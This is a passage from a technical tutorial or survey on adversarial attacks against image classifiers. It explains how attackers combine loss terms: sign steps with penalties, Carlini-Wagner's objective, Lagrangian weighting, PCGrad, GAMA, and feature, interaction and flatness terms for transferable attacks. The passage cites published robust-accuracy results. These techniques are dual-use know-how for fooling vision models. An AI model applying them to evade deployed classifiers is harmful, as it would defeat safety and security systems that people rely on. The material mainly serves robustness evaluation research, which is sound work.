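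The scale also changes during a run. In the original toy classifier, the slopes and thresholds roughly double on the way to the corner of the box at ε = 0.2. For one of the losses they tried on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured a far larger increase in the average gradient, from about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a factor of about 500,000. A weight that suits the start of such a run is therefore badly wrong by the end.

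An attacker can avoid the problem by taking the signs first and adding them afterwards:

α(sign(g) − λ sign(r)).

This step doesn't change when either term is rescaled, but it doesn't account for how strongly each pixel affects the losses. A pixel moves by (1 − λ)α where the two terms push it in opposite directions, and by (1 + λ)α elsewhere. With λ = 0.5, the step in the example is (0.5α, −1.5α, 0.5α, 1.5α). The first and third coordinates are reduced equally, although the main loss is eight times as sensitive to the first. R falls by 2α and L rises by 5.4α. Taking the sign of the sum instead, with any λ between 0.5 and 4, lowers R by the same amount and raises L by 5.6α, while moving no pixel further than α.

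Applying the FGSM derivation to the combined loss shows that sign(g − λr) is the best single step for L − λR under a max-norm limit. With a sum of signs instead, all the conflicting coordinates stop at λ = 1 and reverse at any larger λ.

### A penalty on the squared norm

A common extra term is the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, R = ‖δ‖², which discourages large changes. Its gradient is r = 2δ. At the clean input, δ and r are both zero, so the penalty has no effect on a first step taken from there. FGSM takes only that step, so adding the penalty doesn't change its result. In PGD, the penalty contributes to the gradient from the first step because PGD starts at a random point.

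Under the reversal rule, from the second step on, a pixel turns back once it has moved more than |gᵢ|/(2λ) in the direction of its slope. A pixel with a steep slope therefore goes further than one with a gentle slope, which plain sign steps don't allow.

If the main loss is linear, we can work out exactly where the best point is. The objective is a sum with one part per pixel, gᵢδᵢ − λδᵢ². Each part is a downward parabola with its peak at gᵢ/(2λ). If the peak is outside the ε-box, the nearest edge is the best allowed value. The optimum is therefore

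δ = g/(2λ), clipped to the box.

Here are the results for g = (4, −2, 0.5, 0.1) with ε = 1 and no limit on the pixel range:

| λ | Best δ | Gain in main loss | ℓ2 norm of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 6.60 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | (1, −1, 1, 0.2) | 6.52 | 1.74 |
| 1 | (1, −1, 0.25, 0.05) | 6.13 | 1.44 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5, 0.125, 0.025) | 5.07 | 1.13 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.25, 0.063, 0.013) | 2.53 | 0.56 |

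At the smallest values of the penalty weight λ, the best perturbation δ is the FGSM corner. From λ = 2 upwards, no pixel needs clipping and δ is the raw gradient times a constant, so the penalty restores the gradient magnitudes that taking the sign discards. At λ = 1, the ℓ2 norm of δ is 28% lower than at the corner, while the gain is only 7% lower.

Sign steps of a fixed size end up alternating around this optimum, as they do around any peak inside the box, so an attacker who wants accurate small values has to shrink the steps.

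### The same pull outside the sign

Some update rules apply the pull towards zero separately, after taking the sign:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α(sign(g) − 2λδₜ).

*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes, in its discussion of training, that ordinary gradient descent gives the same result whether the pull is part of the gradient or a separate shrinking of δ. With a sign-based step, the results differ greatly. When the pull is separate, a pixel settles where 2λδᵢ = sign(gᵢ), at a distance of 1/(2λ) from its clean value, regardless of the size of gᵢ. With λ = 1, the example ends near (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whereas putting the pull inside the sign leads towards (1, −1, 0.25, 0.05).

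Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a general version of this. AdamW, an optimiser widely used to train language models, shrinks the weights separately at each step instead of adding a squared-norm penalty to the loss. As a simpler case, Xie and Li analysed sign steps with the same shrinking. Once the point is inside a max-norm box whose size depends only on the strength of the shrinking, every later step is identical to a Frank-Wolfe step in that box. A point outside the box approaches it exponentially fast.

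If the method with the squared-norm pull outside the sign converges, and its step sizes add up to infinity, its limit provably satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum in the max-norm box. The pull therefore acts as a hard max-norm bound when it is outside the sign and as a penalty when it is inside. "PGD with weight decay on δ" could describe either version, so a reader has to check the update formula to see which one an attack uses.

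### Penalty or hard bound

A hard bound sets how large R may be, whereas a penalty sets how much main loss the attacker will give up to lower R by one unit. With a penalty, the attacker learns how large R is only afterwards. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes weights hard to choose. A weight has no meaning on its own because it depends on the units of both terms, but someone can state what they want directly as a level for R.

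For some problems, the bounded and penalised forms are equivalent. If the main loss L is concave, R and the allowed region are convex, and a mild condition ensures that a Lagrange multiplier exists, then there is a weight λ at which the solution of the bounded problem also maximises L − λR. For example, with a linear loss and an ℓ2 bound of ρ, and ignoring the ε-box, the bounded problem gives δ = ρg/‖g‖₂ and the penalised one gives δ = g/(2λ). These are equal when λ = ‖g‖₂/(2ρ). The gradient above has an ℓ2 norm of 4.50, so a bound of 1 corresponds to λ = 2.25.

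But this correspondence holds for only one image. On an image where the gradient is ten times as large, λ = 2.25 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 10. An attacker who uses the same weight for a whole test set therefore uses a different bound for every image.

If the loss rises faster and faster as the perturbation grows, there may be no penalty weight that produces a perturbation of intermediate size. In the toy classifier, for example, the highest loss L for a perturbation of max norm t is 0.41 at t = 0, 0.63 at t = 0.1 and 0.93 at t = 0.2. Suppose an attacker keeps t at or below 0.2 and maximises L − λt. The average slope of L between t = 0 and t = 0.2 is 2.59, so the best choice is t = 0.2 if λ is below 2.59 and t = 0 if λ is above it. No value of λ makes t = 0.1 the best choice, but setting the bound to 0.1 gives that size directly.

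The loss initially rises with t at a rate of only 1.83, so an attacker who follows the slope from the clean image never moves away from that image when λ is between 1.83 and 2.59, even though t = 0.2 has a better combined value.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example of the same kind and prove that no weight gives the right answer. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level, such as 0.5, for which the answer is x = π/6. If c is below 1, the weighted sum cos x + c sin x is lowest at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the sum is lowest at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and far below the limit. At c = 1, the sum is equally low at both ends.

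In general, the trade-off between the two terms forms a curve. A weighted sum can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope, the outline of a string pulled tight around it, so it misses any point in a hollow. Checking for a hollow near the desired level requires solving the bounded problem first, which makes the weight unnecessary.

The choice between penalty and bound also depends on which is easy to enforce. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) compares the two forms of the attacker's problem. Fixing the perturbation bound gives a simple constraint and an irregular objective, while searching for the smallest change that causes an error gives the reverse. Clipping enforces the perturbation bound exactly with almost no computation. There is no formula for the nearest misclassified image, so attacks that search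 for the smallest change usually turn the misclassification requirement into a penalty.

Ramirez and colleagues similarly recommend enforcing a requirement directly in training when projection takes little compute, and keeping fixed penalties for preferences with no clear threshold. In an attack, the ε-box is the obvious requirement to enforce as a bound. A tester who replaced it with a penalty would have to check the size of every perturbation before reporting robust accuracy at a stated ε.

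### Carlini and Wagner's objective

The best-known attack that uses a weighted sum starts from the smallest-change problem. Carlini and Wagner minimise

D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ),

where D is the distance between the two images and f is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target label. Here the constant c multiplies the misclassification term, so a large c does what a small λ does in L − λR.

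Carlini and Wagner state that for some c the solution of this problem is also the smallest successful perturbation. The cosine example shows that this claim can't hold for every choice of functions. However, their preferred f has a cut-off that helps. This f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit, or zero if the target's logit is already the highest.

In the toy classifier, with "dog" as the target, a perturbation of max norm t reduces the gap between cat and dog to 1 − 6t. For every c above 1/6, minimising t + c × max(0, 1 − 6t) gives t = 1/6, the smallest perturbation that closes the gap. Without the cut-off at zero, any c above 1/6 would increase t as far as the pixel range allows. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties with this kind of cut-off from their criticism because such penalties apply only while a requirement is unmet.

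In practice, a very large c leads to a needlessly large perturbation, although the toy example suggests that such a c is a safe choice. With a large c, the first steps of gradient descent reduce f without limiting the distance, which Carlini and Wagner call "overly greedy". On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while c above 1 always led to success but with larger changes.

They look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. This search takes a lot of computation. To compare versions of f, they used binary search to try 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps per value, or 200,000 steps per image. They used Adam for these steps, an optimiser that scales each pixel's slope by a running average of its size.

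### Why they dropped the max-norm penalty

For attacks in the max norm, Carlini and Wagner first tried minimizing c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞, which worked very poorly. The max norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the penalty reduces only the first change, and the second can grow. At the next step the second change is the largest, so the penalty reduces it while the first can grow again. The search then goes back and forth without making progress.

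The same problem is worse with sign steps. When a single pixel has the largest change, r is non-zero only at that pixel, so in each step the penalty can reverse the sign of the update at only one of the thousands of pixels, whatever the value of λ.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the max norm with the total amount by which the changes exceed a limit τ:

c·f(x + δ) + Σ max(0, δᵢ − τ).

This term reduces all the large changes at once. The limit τ starts at 1. Whenever every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current perturbation. It stops when it can no longer bring every change below τ. Reducing τ from 1 to just under 0.1 takes 22 reductions. The constant c starts very low and is doubled until the attack succeeds.

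The final method is close to a search over hard bounds, so a natural comparison is BIM run at different values of ε to find the smallest that succeeds. The table gives the average max norm of targeted changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

| Dataset and target | Penalty with falling τ | BIM with a search over ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 0.13 | 0.14 |
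| MNIST, random target | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest target | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 0.019 | 0.023 |

The attack with the penalty found slightly smaller changes in five of the six cases, but it was about ten times slower. The two attacks also used different losses, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. For the max norm, a simple bound with clipping finds changes that are nearly as small and is much easier to run.

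### Fixed weights, schedules and normalised gradients

Most methods for balancing two loss terms use a rule to choose the weight λ at each step. The simplest rule keeps λ fixed, as constrained PGD does with its penalties for invalid data. A fixed weight needs no extra computation, but *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that the best penalty weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021) therefore computes a separate λ for each image in an attack that penalises visible distortion.

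Other attacks change the weight on a schedule. GAMA lowers the weight of its extra term as the attack proceeds, which suits a term that is useful only for guiding the early steps. Raising the weight makes more sense when the term enforces a requirement on the final image. *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation* (2022) creates altered training images that should look very different to a network while keeping their class. Over five steps, it shortens the step size and raises the weight of the class-preserving penalty exponentially up to 10, so the image can change freely at first and the penalty dominates by the end.

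If the weight λ falls during the attack, the attack needs enough steps after the extra term stops determining the sign to undo the earlier moves in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, the third coordinate has a threshold of 0.5. If λ falls evenly from 1 to 0.1 over ten steps, that pixel moves the wrong way for five steps, stays still for one and moves back for four, so it ends one step on the wrong side of where it started.

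Dividing each gradient by its own norm before combining them makes the step independent of the scale of either loss. With ℓ1 norms, the step is sign(g/‖g‖₁ − λr/‖r‖₁), which is the same as using a weight of λ‖g‖₁/‖r‖₁ at that step. In the example, this weight is 6.6/4 = 1.65 when λ = 1. Multiplying the main loss by 10 raises the weight and the thresholds tenfold, so the step stays the same.

Normalising can enlarge a gradient that should be small. Near the clean image, the gradient of ‖δ‖² is tiny because the perturbation is tiny. Normalising scales it up to full strength, so the penalty opposes a negligible change as strongly as a large one.

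### Removing the part that conflicts

Training one network on several tasks raises the same problem of combining gradients. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. They argue that conflict does most harm when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature, because the larger gradient dominates the sum and the step reduces the loss less than expected.

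Applied to an attack, PCGrad works as follows:

1. Take the two desired directions, g to raise L and −r to lower R.
2. If g·r is zero or negative, they don't conflict, so add them as they are.
3. If g·r is positive, replace g with g − (g·r/‖r‖₂²)r. This is at right angles to r, so a small step along it leaves R unchanged.
4. Remove the part of −r that conflicts with the original g in the same way, and add the two results.

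In the example, g·r is 2.4 and ‖r‖₂² is 4, so g becomes g − 0.6r = (3.4, −2.6, −0.1, 0.7). After both replacements, the sum points in the same direction as g − 1.43r. PCGrad is therefore equivalent to using a weight of 1.43 for this step, which reverses the sign of the third coordinate.

Taking the sign after the projection undoes the protection it was meant to give. If g = (2, 2, −1) and r = (1, 1, 1), the projected g is (1, 1, −2), and a raw step along it leaves R unchanged. A step along its sign, (+, +, −), raises R by α. The original g has the same sign, so the projection has not changed the step. The full PCGrad sum, with both replacements, also has these signs.

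PCGrad is also still sensitive to scale. The table shows which coordinates of the first example reverse when the attacker rescales the main loss.

| Method | L unchanged | L × 10 | L ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 1 | Third | None | First and third |
| Gradients divided by their ℓ1 norms, λ = 1 | Third | Third | Third |
| PCGrad | Third | Third | First and third |
| Division by ℓ1 norms, then PCGrad | Third | Third | Third |

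*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025) uses the last combination to protect photographs of faces from manipulation software. One of its three losses increases the disruption to the software's output, and the other two keep the protected photograph looking like the original. The method divides each loss's gradient by its ℓ1 norm, then uses projection to remove the components that conflict.

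PCGrad stops when the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, because both projections are then zero. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses, it converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to such a point. They expect the second outcome to be rare in training, because each step uses a random sample of the data, and the noise keeps the gradients from being exactly opposite. An attack on a single image with an ordinary network has no such noise. If the image had only one pixel, two conflicting gradients would always be exactly opposite, so PCGrad would never change it.

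Results from multi-task learning also suggest caution for attacks with three or more loss terms. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad must process tasks in random order to work well, and takes this as a hint that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right. *Recon* (2023) measured the angles between task gradients during training and found that methods like PCGrad reduced the number of conflicts only slightly in some cases and increased it in others.

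Removing a gradient's conflict with a second task can bring back its conflict with the first. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) avoids this by making each gradient perpendicular to all the others at once. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes a cruder alternative, Gradient Sign Dropout, which sets one of two conflicting gradients to zero at random.

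### Letting the requirement set the weight

If R has a level that it should not exceed, the attacker can adjust λ according to whether the current image meets it:

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(R − level)),

where η sets how fast the weight changes. This is the Lagrangian method. Combined with sign steps, it has a simple effect. While R is too high, λ rises and conflicting pixels reverse one after another, starting with those that cost the least main loss. Once R is below its level, λ falls and they turn back.

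Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights on a small training task, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave probabilities between about 50% and 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more, so none came within a point of the target. Using the same 20 numbers as values of η, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times. It reached an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight, but the experiment shows that η needs much less precise tuning.

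The method can oscillate, however. On the cosine example, the plain version doesn't converge, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in the weight to get the right answer.

Rony and colleagues applied the augmented Lagrangian, a related method, to adversarial attacks. They look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so the adjustable weight multiplies the misclassification term. The weight rises while the classifier is still right and falls once the classifier is wrong. A second parameter, ρ, controls how sharply the penalty grows when the misclassification requirement is unmet. They increase ρ if the attack has found no error after a set number of steps and is no longer making progress.

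The textbook version solves the problem almost completely for one weight before changing the weight, which takes too long for an attack of a few hundred steps. Rony and colleagues instead update the weight at every step. The weight then occasionally jumped to high values, and each jump enlarged the perturbation. Averaging the weight over recent steps fixed this. For the one MNIST digit they show, averaging reduced the ℓ2 norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. One digit is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but on three datasets the whole attack did about as well as attacks designed for a specific distance, with similar or less computation. It also works for distances that have no convenient projection, such as measures of colour difference. Carlini and Wagner's search over c is equally flexible but needs many complete runs.

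### Switching a term off, or taking turns

A weighted sum can use up the allowed perturbation on a requirement that is already met. Carlini and Wagner's cut-off prevents this for the misclassification term, whose gradient becomes zero as soon as the target's logit is the highest. Moving the cut-off keeps the term active until the target leads by a chosen margin. Replacing R with max(0, R − level) gives an extra term the same kind of cut-off, so r is zero while the requirement holds and the step is the ordinary sign(g). If a step breaks the requirement, the term returns at full weight, so R may move back and forth across the level.

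Another option is to give each term its own steps. Simply alternating between α sign(g) and −α sign(r) is a poor choice, because if the gradients barely change between steps, two steps add up to the sum of signs with λ = 1. In the example, the first pixel would move forward and then back, even though the main loss is steepest in that pixel.

MarginAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, alternates more carefully by choosing the length of each move. The first move is a step towards the decision boundary. Under the max norm, this step follows the sign of the gradient, and its length is a chosen fraction of the gap between the logits divided by the ℓ1 norm of the gap's gradient. In the toy classifier, the gap is 1 and its gradient is (4, −2), so a full step moves each pixel by 1/6 and lands exactly on the boundary. The second move brings the image closer to the original without changing the gap much.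 MarginAttack took far less time than Carlini and Wagner's attack and found smaller perturbations on average. Its proof of convergence applies only near a solution.

When both terms are ways of measuring misclassification, the attacker can use them in sequence. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, changed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that it uses cross-entropy to initialise the attack and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) for the rest. These are the robust accuracies of two networks at ε = 8/255 after 100 steps:

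| Loss in APGD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 44.06% |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 39.59% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% |
| Targeted DLR, one run per target | 67.29% | 38.81% |

Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR closed more than half of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR. On CIFAR-10, it took about a seventh as long as the targeted attack. It also beat DLR alone in all 12 tests. A likely reason the initial loss matters so much is that APGD's long first step determines where in the box the search begins. The reverse order was weaker than DLR alone but stronger than cross-entropy alone, so part of the benefit may come from starting with a different loss.

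## Extra terms that make the attack succeed more often

Researchers have added terms to the loss to help testers who have a model's weights find errors that the main loss alone misses, and to help attackers without the weights find perturbations that transfer from another model. The resulting attacks often work much better than plain BIM or PGD, but the added term is usually only one of several changes and sometimes accounts for little of the improvement.

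### GAMA and its squared-distance term

Sriramanan and colleagues designed the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) to find more errors on the attacked model. Let p(x) be the network's softmax probabilities for the clean image and p(x̃) those for the altered image. GAMA maximises

p_j(x̃) − p_y(x̃) + λ‖p(x̃) − p(x)‖²,

where y is the true class and j the most likely wrong one. The first two terms are the probability margin. The extra term is the squared ℓ2 distance between the two sets of probabilities, so it grows with any change in the output. The weight λ starts at 50 and falls linearly to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, after which the attack maximises the margin alone.

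The idea comes from graduated optimisation, which first maximises a smoothed version of a difficult function and then gradually restores the original. Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate it with the function 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)², which has a low peak of 1 at x = −1 and a high peak of 5.85 at x = 1.37. A search that climbs from x = −2 stops at the low peak. Adding (x + 2)² leaves only one peak, near x = 1.70. If the weight of the added term then falls from 1 to 0, the search follows this peak to the high one at x = 1.37. The example works because the added term grows in the direction of the higher peak. In a network, a larger change in the output may not lead towards an error.

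The gradient of the extra term is

2λ Σ (p_k(x̃) − p_k(x)) ∇p_k(x̃), where the sum runs over all classes k.

The extra term multiplies each class's gradient by the amount its probability has already changed, so it pushes a class that has gained probability further up and one that has lost it further down. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum, since earlier steps affect the current direction. At λ = 50, the multiplier is 100 times the change in probability. A change of 0.01 therefore gives a multiplier of the same size as those in the margin, which multiplies its two gradients by 1 and −1.

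At x̃ = x all the differences are zero, so the extra term can't affect a first step taken from the clean image. GAMA starts at a random corner of the ε-box, which avoids this problem if the distance is measured from the output for the clean image, as in the published formula. But the published algorithm measures it from the output for the random start, so the term is zero at the first step and only the margin determines the initial direction.

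The toy classifier for cat, dog and fox shows that the choice of reference can matter. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the attack starts at (0.7, 0.3), the corner where the correct class, cat, is most likely. The probability of cat is 0.85 there, compared with 0.67 on the clean image. The gradient of the margin is (−0.82, 0.33), which points towards (0.3, 0.7), where the classifier predicts "dog". With the clean image as the reference, the gradient of the squared distance is (0.30, −0.11), which points the other way because the distance also grows when the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class.

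By the reversal rule from the previous section, the extra term keeps both pixels where they are until λ falls below about 3. On GAMA's schedule this happens at step 25, when λ is 2. The attack then crosses the box in one step, because its initial step size is 2ε. If the reference is the random start instead, the first step follows the margin and finds the error. This classifier is too simple for the extra term to be useful, but it shows why λ has to fall to zero.

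### How much the squared-distance term contributes

Sriramanan and colleagues compared GAMA with other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255, running each attack once with 100 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the defences. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | GAMA |
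|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that focuses on misclassified images, with extra data | 62.63% | 58.98% | 57.53% | 57.19% |
| TRADES | 55.60% | 54.18% | 53.92% | 53.29% |
| PGD training | 53.49% | 53.03% | 50.67% | 50.04% |
| One-step training | 46.42% | 46.95% | 44.51% | 43.85% |

Of these attacks, GAMA gave the lowest accuracy on each of the ten defences. One run of GAMA found more errors than five runs of Auto-PGD with DLR. On the first network, accuracy was 5.44 points lower under GAMA than under PGD.

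But GAMA differs from PGD in more than the extra term. Sriramanan and colleagues made the changes one at a time on the TRADES network:

| Version of the attack, 100 steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 55.61% |
| Logit margin instead of cross-entropy | 54.19% |
| Probability margin instead of logit margin | 53.94% |
| With the squared-distance term | 53.73% |
| With a start at a random corner (GAMA) | 53.29% |

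The extra term lowered accuracy by 0.21 points, or about 21 of the 10,000 test images. That is less than a tenth of the total improvement, and the random corner contributed twice as much. These shares could differ if the changes were made in another order, since the term's effect may depend on where the attack starts. With only ten steps and a constant weight, the term didn't help, as accuracy was 54.87% without it and 54.96% with it.

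The schedule matters more than the starting weight. On one of their own networks, Sriramanan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 48.40% with no extra term and 47.76% with the usual schedule. Doubling the initial weight to 100 changed the result by only 0.16 points. Accuracy was 50.64% when λ fell to zero over all 100 steps and 51.74% with a constant weight of about 40, so a badly scheduled term makes the attack weaker than having no extra term. This may be because, as in the toy classifier, a large change in the output need not be a change towards a wrong answer. They had trained this network to keep the same squared distance small, however, so other networks may respond differently.

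Adding the term to cross-entropy lowered the measured accuracy only slightly in the same test, from 52.93% to 52.80%. The term also cannot restore a saturated gradient, because it depends on the slopes of the softmax probabilities, which saturation removes.

The squared-distance term has a larger effect in one-step adversarial training, where the attack has no later steps to correct a bad direction. When Sriramanan and colleagues removed the term from the attack in their one-step method but kept it in the training loss, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.30% to 44.21%. In this setting the attack starts at a noised image and uses the clean image as its reference, so the term isn't zero.

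### Combining several losses

An attacker can combine losses in a weighted sum, switch from one to another during a run, or give each its own run. GAMA uses a weighted sum. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 2026 attack, described in the previous section, switches from cross-entropy to DLR. Switching removes the need to choose a weight, because only one loss determines the gradient at each step.

In GAMA-MT, Sriramanan and colleagues add the squared-distance term to the multi-targeted attack, which runs once for each of the five most likely wrong classes. GAMA-MT was the strongest attack on all ten defences. On the TRADES network it reduced accuracy to 53.09%, compared with 53.17% for five random restarts of GAMA and 53.32% for the multi-targeted attack without the extra term. All three attacks used the same number of steps per image (500), but the differences are small.

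Five targeted runs without the squared-distance term did about as well as five restarts of GAMA. GAMA was stronger against four defences and the targeted runs against five, with one tie. The extra term therefore seems to have much the same effect as naming the target classes, since both stop the search from always following the same runner-up class. With the extra term, though, one run can be enough, which matters on datasets with many classes.

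On MNIST, even GAMA missed many errors that AutoAttack found. One network trained with a one-step method had an accuracy of 87.27% under GAMA and 79.02% under AutoAttack. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute the difference to Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients.

### Feature distances

To avoid overfitting to the source model, which supplies the gradients, many transfer attacks aim at the network's intermediate features, the values that its hidden layers compute, on the theory that different networks learn similar features. The simplest extra term is

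‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖²,

where F is the output of a chosen layer. Like GAMA's term, it has zero gradient at the clean image. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts elsewhere, from an adversarial example made by another attack, and then enlarges the feature distance.

A larger feature distance doesn't always make an error more likely. Suppose a layer has two features, u and v, and the score for the correct class, cat, is 3u. If one perturbation lowers u by 1 and another changes v by 2, the squared distances are 1 and 4. An attack that maximizes the distance would therefore change v, which has no effect on the score. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) instead weights each feature by its effect on the score. To find the weights, it hides random parts of the image, computes the gradient of the score with respect to the features for each version, and averages the results. It then perturbs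 the image to lower the weighted sum of the features. In the example, u would get a weight of 3 and v a weight of 0.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested these attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey of more than a hundred methods. They computed adversarial examples for 1,000 ImageNet-style images on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255, with ten steps of α = 1.6/255. The table gives untargeted success rates on VGG-16 and Inception v3, which are convolutional networks like the source model, ResNet-50, and on ViT, a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. BFA is a later attack that builds on FIA but treats features that help the correct answer differently from those that hinder it.

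| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (baseline with momentum) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| ILA | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% |
| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |

ILA and FIA improved on the baseline against VGG-16 but did slightly worse than the baseline against ViT. This fits the idea that attacks transfer through shared features, since a convolutional network probably shares fewer features with a transformer than with another convolutional network. BFA's much better results show that the choice of weights matters more than attacking features.

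Combining losses hasn't reliably helped with targeted transfer. One attack, SU, lowers the cross-entropy for the target class on both the image and a random crop, while making the features of the two more similar. Another uses a different measure of distance from the target instead of cross-entropy, and adds a triplet loss that pulls the output towards the target class and away from the true one. In the survey's tests, which used ResNet-50 as the source model and 300 steps, the two attacks had average success rates of about 3% and 4% on the other twelve models and defences. An attack that only raises the target's logit averaged 11%, although it succeeded on just 57% of images on ResNet-50 itself, where the other two succeeded on all of them.

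### The interaction penalty

Two pixels interact if changing them together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. For pixels i and j, the interaction is

I = L(both changed) − L(only i changed) − L(only j changed) + L(neither changed).

If the loss is δ₁ + δ₂ + 3δ₁δ₂ and each change is 1, the loss is 5 with both changes, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, so 3 of the 5 units of gain require both changes. Another model may lack the product term, in which case only a gain of 2 would transfer. The Interaction-Reduced attack (IR) therefore maximises L minus λ times the average interaction, which is meant to produce a perturbation whose changes each work on their own.

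The coordinates of a 224 by 224 colour image form about 11 billion pairs, so an attacker has to estimate the average over them from a sample. This makes the penalty noisy or slow to compute.

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, IR did about as well as the momentum baseline, MI-FGSM. The success rates of IR and MI-FGSM were 59.4% and 57.9% on VGG-16, 36.2% and 37.4% on Inception v3, and 14.8% and 14.5% on ViT. The penalty therefore adds little to momentum under these conditions. This doesn't refute the theory that strong interactions hurt transfer, because the penalty may not have reduced them enough in ten steps.

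### Why a flat maximum might transfer better

Most of the recent transfer terms rest on an analogy with training. A network often performs better on new data if its training loss stays low when its weights change slightly. By analogy, an adversarial example might perform better on a new model if the source model's loss stays high when the image changes slightly. The argument has three premises:

1. The loss surfaces of the source and target models are similar near the image, but one is shifted or distorted relative to the other.
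2. A small shift lowers the loss a lot at a sharp peak and only a little at a broad one.
3. The ε-box contains broad peaks that are nearly as high as the sharp ones, and the attacker can find them using only the source model.

Suppose an attack can change one pixel by an amount a between −1 and 1, and the source model's loss has two peaks. The sharp peak, 3 − 20|a + 0.5|, has a height of 3, and the broad peak, 2.5 − 2|a − 0.5|, has a height of 2.5. An ordinary attack is designed to find the highest loss, which is at the sharp peak. If the target model has the same loss shifted by 0.1 along a, its loss is only 1 for the image from the sharp peak but 2.3 for the image from the broad peak.

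The second premise follows from the first by simple arithmetic. The first is more plausible for related networks than for unrelated ones, and transfer results fit this. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, Long, Tian and colleagues computed adversarial examples on Inception v3. Their attack succeeded on 94.2% of images against Inception-ResNet-v2, a close relative, but on only 42.6% against Swin, a transformer. A shift of 0.1 poorly describes the difference between Inception v3 and Swin.

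For the third premise, Long and colleagues estimated the sharpness of the loss peak at the end of three attacks. The values were 12.5 for RAP, 9.3 for PGN and 5.2 for their own attack, NHTR, where larger values mean sharper peaks. Average transfer success rose as sharpness fell, from 53.8% for RAP to 64.1% for PGN and 69.7% for NHTR. This supports the argument, but the three attacks also differ in how many gradients they compute and which points they sample, so flatness could be a side effect of whatever improves transfer. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), whose own attack looks for flat maxima, acknowledge in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* that the theoretical basis for the link is underexplored.

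### Three ways to search for flat maxima

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss near the adversarial example:

maximise over x̃ the minimum of L(x̃ + n), where ‖n‖∞ ≤ ξ.

At each outer step, RAP runs an inner attack that searches for the small change n that lowers the loss most. The outer attack then moves x̃ to raise the loss at x̃ + n. If the loss is close to linear, the inner minimum is about L(x̃) − ξ‖∇L(x̃)‖₁, by the same reasoning used to derive FGSM. RAP therefore works much like a penalty on the size of the gradient.

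PGN, short for penalising gradient norm, uses such a penalty directly. Qiu and colleagues write its objective as

L(x̃) − λ‖∇L(x′)‖₂,

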